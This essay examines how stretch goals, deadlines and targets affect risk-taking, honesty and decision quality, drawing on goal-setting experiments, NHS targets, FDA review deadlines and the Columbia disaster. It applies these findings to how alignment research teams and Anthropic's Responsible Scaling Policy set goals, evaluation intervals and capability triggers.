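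The researchers assigned only the goals at random in these experiments, so the goals must have caused the differences in risk-taking, commitment and spread. It is harder to establish how those effects influence one another. Students who fell further short in the second round were less committed before the third, by about 1.2 points on a ten-point scale for each standard deviation of shortfall. That fits the theory, but some students might have played badly because they were already losing interest.

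### Aiming for about half the goal

Before the first round, the two groups of students were about equally committed to their goals, at 5.39 for the stretch group and 5.75 for the moderate group. By the third round, commitment had fallen to 3.99 in the stretch group and risen to 6.12 in the moderate group. An earlier experiment that Ordóñez and colleagues describe may help explain the fall. People with a hard goal on an attention or intelligence test scored higher than people with an easy one, but afterwards doubted their own concentration and intelligence.

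However, the scores may exaggerate the loss of determination. The questionnaire included statements such as "It is unrealistic for me to expect to reach all of the annual goals", and after two rounds, a student who was still trying hard might well have agreed. The bonuses could also have contributed, because they were paid only for goals that students met. A student with no hope of meeting the next goal had no financial reason to care about it.

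The researchers used these scores to estimate what the students were really aiming for. The method is the weighted average of goal and performance described earlier, with the commitment score, divided by ten, as the weight. Take a student with a commitment of 0.4, a goal of $820 million and a past profit of $185 million, which was the stretch group's median in the final round:

0.4 × 820 + 0.6 × 185 = 328 + 111 = 439

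This student is in effect aiming for $439 million, a little over half the assigned goal. With a commitment of 0.54, the group's level before the first round, the student's private target would be $528 million, so the drop in commitment has lowered it by almost $90 million.

When the researchers calculated aspirations using each student's own commitment score and previous result, the stretch group's average was $438 million, 47 percent below its goal, and the moderate group's was $117 million, 18 percent below. Although the stretch group's aspiration fell much further below its goal, it was still almost four times the moderate group's. A manager might welcome that, but the stretch group also had a much larger gap between its aspirations and its results, and so more reason to take risks.

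These aspiration levels are estimates, so the direction of the drift is more certain than the dollar amounts. Nobody asked the students what profit they hoped for, and a rating of 4 out of 10 on a questionnaire may not mean that a student gave the official goal a weight of exactly 40 percent.

Lowering or giving up a goal is sometimes the right decision. Ordóñez and colleagues cite the 1996 disaster on Mount Everest, in which eight climbers died, including the expedition leaders Rob Hall and Scott Fischer. The two guides had identified so closely with reaching the summit that they made risky decisions to get there instead of giving up the goal.

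Goal erosion is dangerous in a company when it happens privately. If an alignment team has started to aim for half of what its leaders announced, the leaders may still plan future models as if the whole result were coming. A company can avoid this by revising the goal in public, as Anthropic has done with its safety goals. Gary and colleagues kept the goals in their study fixed, so they could not test whether this helps. They suggest that a more realistic goal might protect morale and prevent reckless changes of strategy, but also that goals which keep adapting to poor results can erode.

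### When a wide spread is worth having

The best argument for stretch goals may be that people are too cautious without them. *Partition at Your Own Risk* (2023) studies 20,133 employees at 18 large firms who chose their own goals in a programme with all-or-nothing pay. Nearly half chose lower goals than the study's benchmark predicted. In *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake* (2019), Rabin and Bazerman argue that managers are often wrong to avoid risk, and that they should consider their decisions as a portfolio instead of one at a time. A manager who turns down every project with a 40 percent chance of success may be passing up projects that together would almost certainly make money.

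For the same reason, the wide spread of results in the airline experiments can be good for someone who owns many airlines and bad for someone who owns only one. Gary and colleagues compare a venture capital fund with a family that has most of its wealth in one medium-sized business. The fund can lose money on most of its companies and still do well if one of them becomes an Apple or Amazon. The family has no other companies to make up for a bankruptcy.

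In 1976 the chairman of Continental Illinois, a conservative American bank, announced that within five years the bank's lending would match that of any other bank. According to Ordóñez and colleagues, the bank then pursued borrowers aggressively and bought loans from smaller banks that had lent to very risky customers. When the borrowers defaulted on a massive scale, the government had to bail it out. If a hundred banks had set the same goal, one might have succeeded spectacularly, but Continental's depositors depended on how one bank did.

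Research can be more like venture capital, because a field may need only one solution. If each of n independent teams has a probability p of finding it, the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Take p = 0.13, the share of students who reached the $820 million goal or came close. One team then has a 13 percent chance, and ten teams have a 75 percent chance between them. Nobody in the moderate group can have reached $820 million, because its results were too tightly bunched. If only an outcome like that is of any use, ten teams with stretch goals are far better than ten teams with moderate ones, even if most of them fail badly. (The 13 percent comes from students playing an airline game, so it is no estimate of anyone's chance of solving alignment.)

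The 75 percent depends on the teams being independent. Suppose all ten rely on the same assumption, which has an even chance of being true. If it is true, each team has a 26 percent chance of success, and if it is false, none can succeed. Each team still has a 13 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 48 percent. Adding more teams could never raise it above 50 percent. Researchers who read the same papers, study similar models and move between the same few companies probably share quite a few assumptions.

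People also have to be able to recognise the best result. In the simulation, they only had to look at the profit. Alignment has no agreed test of success, so the method that looks best out of ten may be the one whose flaws the tests happen to miss. Bolder and more varied attempts make an excellent method more likely, but they may also make it more likely that a flawed method looks excellent.

### One alignment team, or many

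A company with one alignment team is in the family's position unless partial success is worthless, in which case the team loses nothing by taking the long shot. Gary and colleagues say something similar about winner-take-all markets, where firms may have to "go for broke or die trying". But partial success in alignment is often useful. For example, a better way to catch a model that is hiding something helps a company monitor its current models, even if the method would fail on a much more capable one.

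The typical result also matters more when there is only one team. The airline experiments gave conflicting results on this, with median profit under a stretch goal far lower among the managers and somewhat higher among the students. The students had annual targets and a training session, and they worked alone, so it is hard to say which difference mattered. The groups were also small enough that the conflict might be due to chance.

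A company can build a small portfolio of its own by dividing the team, for example by having three groups pursue unrelated, risky ideas while a fourth improves methods that already work. This takes slack, because each group needs enough staff and compute to give its idea a fair trial. Leaders also have to accept that most of the risky groups will probably fail. Gary and colleagues ask who bears the extra risk when 80 percent or more of managers miss their stretch goals, and whether those managers keep their jobs. If they lose their jobs, Manso's point about tolerating early failure applies, and all four groups end up working on safe projects.

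A field of many companies, universities and charities can make better use of stretch goals, as long as its teams try different things and publish their failures. If they don't publish, other teams will waste time on the same dead ends. Funders can encourage variety by supporting approaches that the leading companies have neglected, even if they aren't the most likely to succeed.

The argument that only the best of many attempts matters applies to finding a method, but not to using one. Suppose five companies each build very capable AI systems, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of relying on an alignment method that doesn't work. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. If one such failure could do serious harm outside the company responsible, the public depends on the worst of the five decisions, and more variation among them makes the worst one worse.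 So a research funder may want alignment teams to take bold risks in the laboratory, while the people who decide whether to release a model should take as few as they can.

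## How targets lead to gaming and misreporting

People who fall short of a hard goal may take bigger risks or quietly aim lower, and some falsely claim to have reached it. Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, measured how often people make such false claims by letting students mark their own work.

### The word experiment

The researchers gave 154 undergraduates seven letters at a time and one minute to make as many English words from them as possible. After two practice rounds, the students played seven rounds that counted. One group simply had to do its best. A second had a goal of nine words a round, with no reward for reaching it. Students in the third group had the same goal and earned $2 each time they met it. Nine words was a hard goal, at the 90th percentile of performance in a pilot test.

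The students then had at least 25 minutes to check their own answers with Scrabble dictionaries. On a separate answer sheet, they ticked a box for each round to show whether they had made nine valid words. The experimenters left the room while the students did this. Students in the third group paid themselves from an envelope of 14 one-dollar bills and returned what they hadn't earned.

Workbooks and answer sheets went into separate sealed boxes, so it looked as if nobody could compare them. But each student's final round used a unique set of letters, which appeared on both documents. The researchers matched the two by these letters without learning anyone's name.

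A student can only overstate a round that they missed, so the researchers calculated:

overstatement score = missed rounds claimed as successes ÷ missed rounds

A student who missed six rounds and claimed success in two of them would score 2/6, or 0.33.

| | Do your best | Nine words, no reward | Nine words, $2 a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 57 | 44 | 53 |
| Average overstatement score | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
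| Students who overstated at least once | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| Average share of students who made nine words in a round | 12.0% | 13.0% | 24.3% |
| Average share who claimed to have done so | 13.5% | 17.7% | 33.3% |
| False claims after exactly eight valid words | 4 of 27 | 10 of 29 | 16 of 33 |

Both groups with goals overstated their results significantly more than the group without one. The two groups with goals did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that the money mattered. *Motivated to disengage*, a later paper on goals and cheating, likewise argues that the pursuit of rewards doesn't fully explain such cheating.

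A manager who saw only the answer sheets would have overestimated the effect of both goals. The unrewarded goal appeared to raise the success rate by 4.2 percentage points, but the actual difference was 1 point. The rewarded goal appeared to raise it by 19.8 points, but the actual difference was 12.3. Even the actual gains are uncertain, because the groups did not differ significantly in how many valid words they made. This may be because one minute is too short for extra persistence to help.

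False claims were most common after a near miss. Some students with goals overstated their results in some rounds and admitted a miss in others. They averaged 7.46 valid words in the rounds they overstated and 5.00 in the rounds they reported honestly. Students in the rewarded group made a false claim 48 percent of the time when they had made exactly eight words. The researchers had predicted this pattern because a small lie is easier to justify than a big one, and a near miss is more painful to admit than a large one.

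Honest mistakes also cluster just below a threshold. A student who lists nine words without noticing that one is invalid has eight valid words and makes a false claim in good faith. In the do-your-best group, 15 percent of eight-word rounds ended in a false claim, which gives a rough idea of how often this happens. The researchers also counted understatements, because a careless student should deny a real success about as often as they claim a false one. Overstatement scores were significantly higher than understatement scores in both groups with goals, but the two were about equal in the do-your-best group.

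The researchers concluded that many of the false claims were calculated lies. Their test rules out carelessness as the whole explanation, but it doesn't distinguish students who lied from students who counted a doubtful ninth word without checking the dictionary.

Most students were honest, including 70 percent of those with a reward at stake. Only one student took money they hadn't claimed on the answer sheet, and it was one dollar. Students who overstated their results were no more committed to the goal than those who didn't. Schweitzer and colleagues warn that goals may not increase dishonesty where other people can see the work, and that people may behave differently when they set their own goals.

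### The dispute over *Goals Gone Wild*

*Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez et al., 2009) argues that managers prescribe goals far too freely. Its main cases include Sears and Ford. Sears gave its car repair staff a sales quota of $147 an hour, and they overcharged customers and did unnecessary repairs. Ford's chief executive wanted a car that weighed under 2,000 pounds, cost under $2,000 and was ready for 1970. Managers signed off on safety checks that nobody had performed, and the resulting car, the Pinto, could catch fire in a collision. The disk drive maker MiniScribe shipped bricks to customers in place of drives to meet its shipping targets.

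The paper distinguishes two kinds of cheating. Sears mechanics used dishonest methods to make real sales, while employees at Bausch and Lomb, which had also set sales targets, reported sales that never took place.

Locke and Latham, whose theory the paper criticised, replied in the same journal. They called the evidence "largely anecdotes" and asked about the experiment with words, "fair enough, but is this a typical finding?" Their critics' rejoinder, *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009), quotes both remarks. The tone was unusually hostile for an academic journal. CBS News' *When Academics Go Wild* quoted Locke and Latham's description of the critics as "reporters with an axe to grind".

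In the rejoinder, Ordóñez and colleagues compared their cases to early reports of heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx, an arthritis drug. Those reports proved nothing, but they gave the manufacturer a reason to investigate. The critics also added the case of General Motors, where executives in 2002 wore pins with the number 29 because they wanted 29 percent of the American market. The company expanded its interest-free loans to reach that share and lost money on each vehicle. The critics agreed that the experiment with words wasn't typical, because goal-setting experiments rarely give anyone a chance to cheat. Latham and Locke replied again in the same issue with *Science and Ethics* (2009), which discusses what should count as evidence against goal setting.

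Locke and Latham were right about the cases. The critics chose them because they had gone badly, just as Collins and Porras chose companies that had gone well. Nobody counted the companies that set a similar quota and had no scandal, so the cases can't show how much a quota raises the risk. General Motors is a particularly weak example because it already had 28.2 percent of the market, so a target of 29 percent was hardly a stretch goal, and the problem was a badly chosen measure more than dishonesty.

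But asking what is typical does not help Locke and Latham's case much. An experiment cannot show whether goals make people cheat if participants have no way to cheat, so hundreds of such experiments don't outweigh one that gave people the opportunity.

Later research has narrowed the claim. *Reconceptualizing goal setting's dark side* (Welsh, Bush and colleagues, 2019) reports laboratory and field studies in which learning goals reduced unethical behaviour without reducing performance, while outcome goals did more harm when they were harder. *The dark side of consecutive high performance goals* (Welsh and Ordóñez, 2014) argues that pursuing one high goal after another depletes people's self-control. If so, a long series of difficult milestones could encourage more cheating than a single target.

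The experiments are evidence that difficult outcome goals lead some people to misreport when they think nobody will check. The kind of goal seems to matter a great deal, so the experiments don't support a case against goals in general. They also come from a small, overlapping group of researchers, so replications by others would be more useful than further studies by the same people.

### Three ways to game a target

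Better evidence on organisations comes from the English National Health Service. From 2001 the government gave each hospital trust, and later other types of trust, a public rating of zero to three stars, based largely on a few key targets. Chief executives of zero-star trusts risked losing their jobs. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) examined the results for three forms of gaming that scholars had documented in Soviet industry: ratchet effects, threshold effects and output distortions. They did not study laboratories, so the research equivalents below are inferences.

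A ratchet effect occurs when officials base next year's target on this year's performance. Managers hold back because far exceeding the target would earn them a harder one. A wise Soviet factory director would produce 105 percent of the plan but never 125 percent. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found clear ratchet effects in health care cost targets in the 1990s, though they don't say how large the effects were.

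Targets can also be lowered after they are missed. The Welsh ambulance service had to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes by the end of 2001. It missed that target, then missed the lower targets of 65 percent in 2004 and 60 percent in 2005, according to Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*. They do not accuse the service of failing on purpose. Still, managers who expect an easier target after each failure have less reason to fix the problem.

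A ratchet, in which managers base each new target on the latest results, could lead a research team to hide early progress. Suppose a team has a target of detecting half of the faults that colleagues have planted in a model, and its new method already finds 80 percent. Reporting 80 percent might raise next year's target to 95, so the team could report 55 instead and look successful for several years. Meanwhile, other safety researchers would keep using a worse method. A single distant target gives a team less reason to do this, unless its managers also set new milestones every year based on its latest results.

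Threshold effects occur because a target rewards people for reaching a set level but not for exceeding it. People below that level have a reason to improve, but those above it can let their performance slip. English emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours. The King's Fund, a health think tank, cites a 2009 analysis which found that 66 percent of patients admitted to a ward were moved there in the last ten minutes before the deadline. Some of these patients probably got a bed sooner because of the target, but others may have waited longer than necessary because the deadline had not yet arrived.

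When a result is judged only by whether it meets a threshold, changing what counts can help as much as improving performance. The ambulance target applied only to immediately life-threatening calls, and each trust decided for itself which calls those were. Bevan and Hamblin report a fivefold difference between trusts in the share of emergency calls classed this way. Staff at many trusts alleged that colleagues reclassified calls to meet the target, but inspectors found hard evidence of it only once.

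A research team could similarly narrow a definition to meet a target. Anthropic's 2027 goal is for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model. "Problems" could mean every harmful tendency a model might have, or only the kinds that researchers already know how to look for. A team could detect most of the known kinds long before it could detect most of the harmful tendencies a model might have. The wording allows the narrower meaning, but that isn't evidence that anyone at Anthropic has taken advantage of it.

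Output distortion means reaching a target by sacrificing something nobody measures. One major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. Twenty-five patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and Bevan and Hood think the true number was probably higher.

Researchers with a target might choose a problem because progress on it is easy to measure. For example, an alignment team might work on a benchmark for harmful answers, where it can show steady improvement, instead of on methods for aligning systems much smarter than people. Scientists often have good reasons to start with a measurable problem, but they are gaming the target when they present progress on that problem as progress on the one they set aside.

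Teams can also count activity as progress, for example by reporting how many papers they wrote or tests they ran. Ordóñez and colleagues give the example of a university that bases tenure mainly on how many articles a professor has published, at the expense of teaching and of the articles' impact. They also describe a stock-choosing experiment in which participants with difficult goals for both quantity and quality sacrificed quality.

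### Real progress and false records

A target can improve performance even when some staff game it. After gaming came to light at one ambulance service, inspectors reanalysed response times across England and found that staff in about a third of trusts had "corrected" times to under eight minutes. The clearest sign was a spike in responses at eight minutes and a shortage just after. Bevan and Hamblin report that these corrections improved a trust's figures by at most 6 percent, while trusts had improved by up to 20 percent since 1999. England was also the only part of the United Kingdom to meet the target. The other parts had the same target but no star ratings, and none reached even 60 percent.

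Bevan and Hamblin conclude that managers are unlikely to take a target seriously if they have nothing to gain by gaming it. They therefore want designers of strong targets to plan for gaming from the start. This suggests that a research organisation's goal with no consequences attached may avoid gaming mainly because people ignore it.

Other NHS figures are harder to interpret. According to official figures for 2004–05, emergency departments dealt with 96 percent of patients within four hours, but only 77 percent of patients in a survey said they had been dealt with in that time. Some patients may have misremembered how long they waited, but memory errors seem unlikely to explain the whole 19-point gap.

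Bevan and Hood see four possibilities when an organisation reports that it has met a target. It may have done well in every respect, neglected work that nobody measures, met the letter of the target while defeating its purpose, or missed the target and manipulated the data. Officials cannot tell which from the reported figure alone. Bevan and Hood also suggest that ministers who wanted good news had little incentive to audit it. Leaders of a company that grades its own research goals could have just as little incentive to check the grades.

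Inspectors could find the spike at eight minutes because ambulance services record thousands of response times. A four-year research goal produces one final result, so an outsider has no pattern of results to check for anything odd.

### Lying and wishful reading

Someone who changes a response time from 8 minutes 20 seconds to 7 minutes 55 seconds knows that the new figure is false. People can also reach a false conclusion sincerely, by settling on the most welcome reading of an ambiguous result, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. *Understanding the Ethical Cost of Organizational Goal-Setting* (Barsky, 2008) proposes that goals can keep people from recognising an ethical problem, and can also make it easier for them to excuse conduct they would otherwise consider wrong.

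The ambulance services provide examples of both clear and possible misreporting. At Wiltshire's service, auditors found that control room staff had manually changed the response times of nearly 600 life-threatening calls. Some other services looked faster because they did not start the clock as soon as a call came in, but for years the official rule was to start timing only once staff had taken the details of the call. An employee who started the clock late could have been cheating or following a reasonable reading of the rule.

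When a research target has no agreed test, researchers are more likely to persuade themselves that they have met it than to lie about it. Students in the word experiment could look up a disputed word in a dictionary, but nobody has an equivalent for deciding whether alignment is solved. A team may also sincerely believe that it is just short of success, and the students made the most false claims when they were just short of their goal.

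Researchers have many chances to read results generously. Suppose there are five defensible ways to score an experiment, and a method that doesn't work has a 20 percent chance of looking good on each. If the five chances are independent, the probability that the method looks good on at least one is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

So a team that tries all five ways of scoring and reports the best result will seem to have evidence for a useless method about two-thirds of the time, without falsifying anything. Ways of scoring usually overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 20 percent.

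Even if nobody can define a solution to alignment, people can still lie about how many tests a method failed or how much computing power a team received. Auditors can catch those lies by checking records, but they can't use records to catch wishful reading, because the records are accurate. A team can better guard against wishful reading by writing down what would count as failure before it runs the experiment, and by letting someone else choose the test.

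Bevan and Hood recommend keeping some uncertainty about how and when inspectors will measure performance. They compare this to speed cameras: drivers may know where the cameras are but not which ones are switched on. In alignment research, an outside group could train models with hidden faults and not tell the research team which models have them. The team could still overfit to the kinds of fault it expects, but it couldn't adjust its method to the particular models in the test.

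People also need to be able to report bad news without ruining their careers. Bevan and Hood describe how St George's, a London hospital trust, twice drew attention to poor results in its own heart and lung transplant programme and suspended the operations before the government stepped in. They warn that under a target system, honest managers may stop being so open when they see others prosper by gaming. Learning goals make honesty less risky, because people can meet them even when the answer is disappointing.

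## How a fixed deadline changes the work

Most of the goals described so far were difficult and had a deadline, so it is hard to tell what effect the deadline had by itself. A deadline can change how people work even on an ordinary task.

Gersick (1988), in *Time and Transition in Work Teams*, followed eight project groups through every meeting. The groups included students analysing a business case, a bank team designing a new type of account, and university staff planning a computer science institute. The projects lasted from seven days to six months.

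Each group settled on an approach almost at once and kept to it until midway between its first meeting and its deadline. It then dropped its old habits, went back to its supervisors, and made rapid progress with a new plan, which it spent the second half carrying out. A group with two weeks would change course after about one week, and a group with three months after about six weeks. The groups seemed to respond more to the calendar than to how much work they had finished.

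Gersick did not choose the groups at random, and she developed her theory from the same transcripts that support it. Psych Safety's *Time and Transition in Work Teams* notes that Seers and Woodruff (1997) later reported that the pattern comes from people pacing themselves towards a deadline and has little to do with how groups mature. This reading is more useful to a research manager, because managers can set deadlines. It also suggests a danger in distant deadlines. If the pattern holds over longer periods, which nobody has shown, a team with four years could spend two of them on whatever approach it happened to start with.

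### Why the date is usually too early

People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, even when they know that similar work ran late before. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their final-year theses. The average prediction was 33.9 days, but the average thesis took 55.5. Only about 30 percent of the students finished by the date they had predicted. The students also predicted how long they would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and the average was 48.6 days, still about a week less than the actual average.

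Buehler and colleagues found that people imagine how their plan will unfold instead of consulting past experience, and that they explain away earlier delays as one-off events. The students knew how to write a thesis, so a lack of method doesn't explain their error. People did not underestimate how long others would take, so a research team might get a better date by asking colleagues outside the project. Even those colleagues would have little experience to draw on if nobody had solved a similar problem.

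A deadline that is too early puts people under time pressure. In *Creativity Under the Gun*, Amabile, Hadley and Kramer (2002) studied how this affects creative work, using more than 9,000 daily diary entries from 177 employees on 22 project teams at seven American companies. The employees rated the pressure they felt each day and described what had happened at work, and the researchers looked for signs of creative thinking. People were less likely to think creatively on high-pressure days, and the effect lasted into the following days.

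Time pressure did not reduce creativity when people could concentrate on one activity for most of the day and believed that the work was urgent for a good reason. Few high-pressure days were like that, and people more often rushed between meetings and unrelated tasks. The researchers did not assign the pressure at random, so a project in trouble could have caused both the pressure and a shortage of ideas. Other studies have reached conflicting results. Still, a manager who can't move a deadline can apply this finding by canceling meetings so that people have time to concentrate.

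### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Regulators are useful for studying deadlines because they make many similar decisions whose quality can be judged later. In 1992 Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collect fees from drug companies, and in return the agency agreed to time limits on its reviews. It later had to decide on 90 percent of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* (2008).

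Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it left the market for safety reasons or later received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious label warning. In the paper's first version, 14 percent of the drugs approved just before a deadline had such a problem, compared with 3 percent of the others.

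The FDA denied that deadlines affected safety and pointed out errors in the data. Carpenter admitted that the researchers had left out "four or five" black-box warnings, but said some were also missing from the agency's own records. *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* (KFF Health News, 2008) gives the corrected figures as 15 percent of 88 drugs approved soon before a deadline and 5 percent of 226 others.

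Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. A gap that large is unlikely to arise by chance, but it rests on very few drugs. If three of the 13 proved safe and three more in the second group proved to have problems, the figures would be 11 and 6 percent, and chance could easily explain the difference, so the dispute over a handful of warnings was serious.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) returned to the question with a longer sample. It first showed that the deadlines changed when the agency made its decisions. Among priority drugs still under review, the approval rate was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, after the deadline, it had dropped nearly twelvefold. There was no such peak before 1992. The agency stood to lose tens of millions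 of dollars in fees if it missed its targets, but a drug already late no longer counted towards them, so reviewers had less reason to hurry with it. English emergency departments faced a similar incentive under their four-hour target.

The 2012 paper then compared later safety problems among 337 drugs. Compared with the others, drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Based on records of the FDA's advisory committees, the researchers suggest that reviewers had too little time at the end to work out warning labels and plans for managing risks. If so, the drugs might still have deserved approval, but doctors learned too late how to use them safely.

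Another explanation is that difficult cases take longer. Reviewers may argue about a risky drug for months and decide just before the deadline, but the drug would have caused trouble whenever they approved it. To test this, Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs approved just before the deadline with drugs approved after a similar length of review before deadlines existed, and got similar results. However, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, object that the paper contains clear data errors and omits obvious confounding factors. When they corrected for both, the link was no longer robust or statistically significant. Nardinelli, who was an economist at the FDA, had an interest in the outcome, as did Carpenter, who was defending his earlier work.

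Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found a similar pattern with dates that no law had set. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, they report that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. About 20 percent of approvals come in the December surge, according to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020), compared with about 8 percent per month if approvals were spread evenly. Drugs approved in these surges had more adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths, and the link was strongest for the most rushed drugs.

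This makes it harder to attribute the whole effect to difficult cases, since there is no obvious reason for a risky drug's review to end at Christmas. Regulators might still use the end of the year to clear difficult files they had been putting off. Together, the studies make it likely that rushing to meet a date lowers the quality of some decisions, but the size of the effect is uncertain. They also don't show that the FDA's deadlines were a mistake, because a fair assessment would have to include the patients who benefited from getting an effective drug more than a year earlier.

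### The countdown to Node 2

On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia lifted off, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the shuttle's left wing. Columbia broke up on its way home 16 days later, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) devoted part of chapter 6 of its 2003 report to another date, 19 February 2004, when a shuttle was due to deliver Node 2, the section that would complete the American core of the International Space Station.

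Columbia was not flying to the space station. But the station was late and over budget, and NASA needed to convince the White House and Congress that it could keep to a schedule. The date was realistic when managers approved it in 2001, and they assumed they could postpone it if necessary. Then technical problems grounded the shuttles in the summer of 2002. The delays moved the earlier flights but not the final date, so NASA had to prepare ten launches in less than 16 months.

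NASA headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the deadline. In monthly briefings for the agency's head, more than half of the slides typically covered how many spare days remained. Managers gained extra days by cutting back some tests, doing more tasks in parallel and having people work through the holidays. Seven flight controllers on Columbia's last mission lacked current certifications, and most of them were due to work on the next mission too.

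By December 2002, managers estimated that Node 2 would fly between 19 March and 19 April 2004, but the slide that gave this estimate listed the target as 19 February. Staff had a reputation for never refusing a challenge, and bosses praised them for each day they saved. Nobody wanted to be the one to say that the date was impossible. Unlike participants in the airline experiments, who privately lowered their goals, the managers admitted that they would probably miss the target and kept taking risks to meet it.

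The date's contribution to the deaths is harder to judge. In October 2002, foam had come off another shuttle's tank in the same place. For the first time, managers did not classify such a loss as an in-flight anomaly, a category that called for a more serious response. Instead, they asked for an investigation due after the next launch. During Columbia's flight, the head of the mission team mostly asked what the foam strike would mean for the following flight. CAIB concluded that the schedule "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled both incidents.

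That wording is suitably cautious, because foam had hit shuttles since the first flight in 1981, and NASA had been treating it as a maintenance problem long before anyone chose a date for Node 2. Senior managers denied that there was undue pressure, but the investigators found that the evidence supported the staff who said there was. The case for blaming the date is strong for the reduced testing and lapsed certifications, but weaker for the decisions about foam.

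The investigators said ambitious schedules are often a sign of a healthy institution, but asked NASA to keep checking whether the risks it was taking to meet a date were acceptable. In practice, this means someone needs the authority to move the date.

### Three days late at Anthropic

AI companies face a small version of the same choice when they test their models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. In October 2024 the company disclosed several failures to follow the first version of those rules, including completing its latest evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended.

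Anthropic said its teams had used the extra days to improve their elicitation, which means getting a model to show the full extent of its abilities. A poor evaluation can make a model look safer than it is, so a three-day delay for a better one seems sensible. Anthropic then doubled the interval between evaluations to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality elicitation. That is a bigger change, because a model can improve a great deal in three more months.

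A rough calculation shows what the decision depends on. Suppose that a model gains a dangerous ability at some random moment between two evaluations, and that each evaluation has a probability p of detecting it. The average wait before the company finds out is

average wait = interval ÷ 2 + interval × (1 − p) ÷ p

If careful evaluations every six months detect the ability 90 percent of the time, the average wait before detection is 3.7 months. If rushed evaluations every three months detect it 50 percent of the time, the average wait is 4.5 months, so the longer interval is better. But if the rushed evaluations detect it 70 percent of the time, the average wait is 2.8 months, and the company should have kept the shorter interval. These percentages are invented, and Anthropic has not published real ones.

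The formula also assumes that each evaluation has an independent chance of detecting the ability. If testers leave out the same technique every time, they may keep missing the same ability, however often they test. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having a model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. It judged that the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. The company was assessing its own work, but it did publish the lapses, which outsiders would have had little chance of discovering.

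### Dates and triggers

Under a capability trigger, a company must have a safeguard ready before a model reaches a stated capability, whenever that happens. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For such models, the company's plan includes filtering dangerous requests and protecting the model from theft. Anthropic tests its models because many of its safeguards depend on what the models can do.

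Suppose a company promises a safeguard by 1 July 2027. If its models become dangerous that March, the team can meet its date and still be four months late. If they become dangerous in 2029, the team may have rushed for no reason. A trigger avoids both problems because it ties the deadline to the danger instead of a date, but staff can't count down to it. The groups Gersick studied changed course halfway to a known deadline, and a team can't tell when it is halfway to an event whose date is unknown.

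A trigger also doesn't protect a team from the planning fallacy. If engineers expect a safeguard to take 12 months and the dangerous capability to arrive in 18, they might reasonably spend the first six months on something else. But if they underestimate the work as badly as the psychology students did, the safeguard will take nearly 20 months, and they will be late even if they start today.

Alignment researchers have a real deadline. Apollo could have been a year late and still reached the Moon, but a method for aligning a very capable system loses much of its value if companies have already built the system and begun to rely on it. That deadline depends on how fast AI capabilities improve, so any calendar date for solving alignment is partly a guess about that pace, and a team could meet its date and still be too late.

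Companies can postpone the deadline by building or releasing their models more slowly. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to put adequate safeguards in place whatever its competitors did, but the February 2026 version dropped that unconditional commitment. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and promises to follow some of the recommendations if it can be confident that its competitors are too.

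The argument is reasonable for any one company, but every company can make it, and if they all do, none will stop. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. That leaves the decision to its own judgement at a time when commercial pressure may be strongest. Anthropic suggests solving this by having outside bodies decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether the case is good enough.

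### When nobody can measure the trigger

A trigger works only if people can tell that a model is approaching it. Anthropic's first policy called for a safety buffer, so that evaluations would warn people while a model was still a sixfold increase in scale away from the danger. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its evaluations in one area to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not give confident predictions of that kind. It had relied on observation and rough estimates instead.

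Even a perfectly measured buffer would protect the company for a limited time. If the scale of its models doubles every four months, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months, longer than the six months between evaluations. If the scale doubles every two months, the buffer lasts about five months, and a model could exceed it before the next evaluation. So a six-month interval that was safe can become unsafe if progress speeds up.

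The wording of a threshold can also be ambiguous. In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI improves or doubling the productivity of researchers. These differ because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for chips or experiments. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant the rate at which AI improves.

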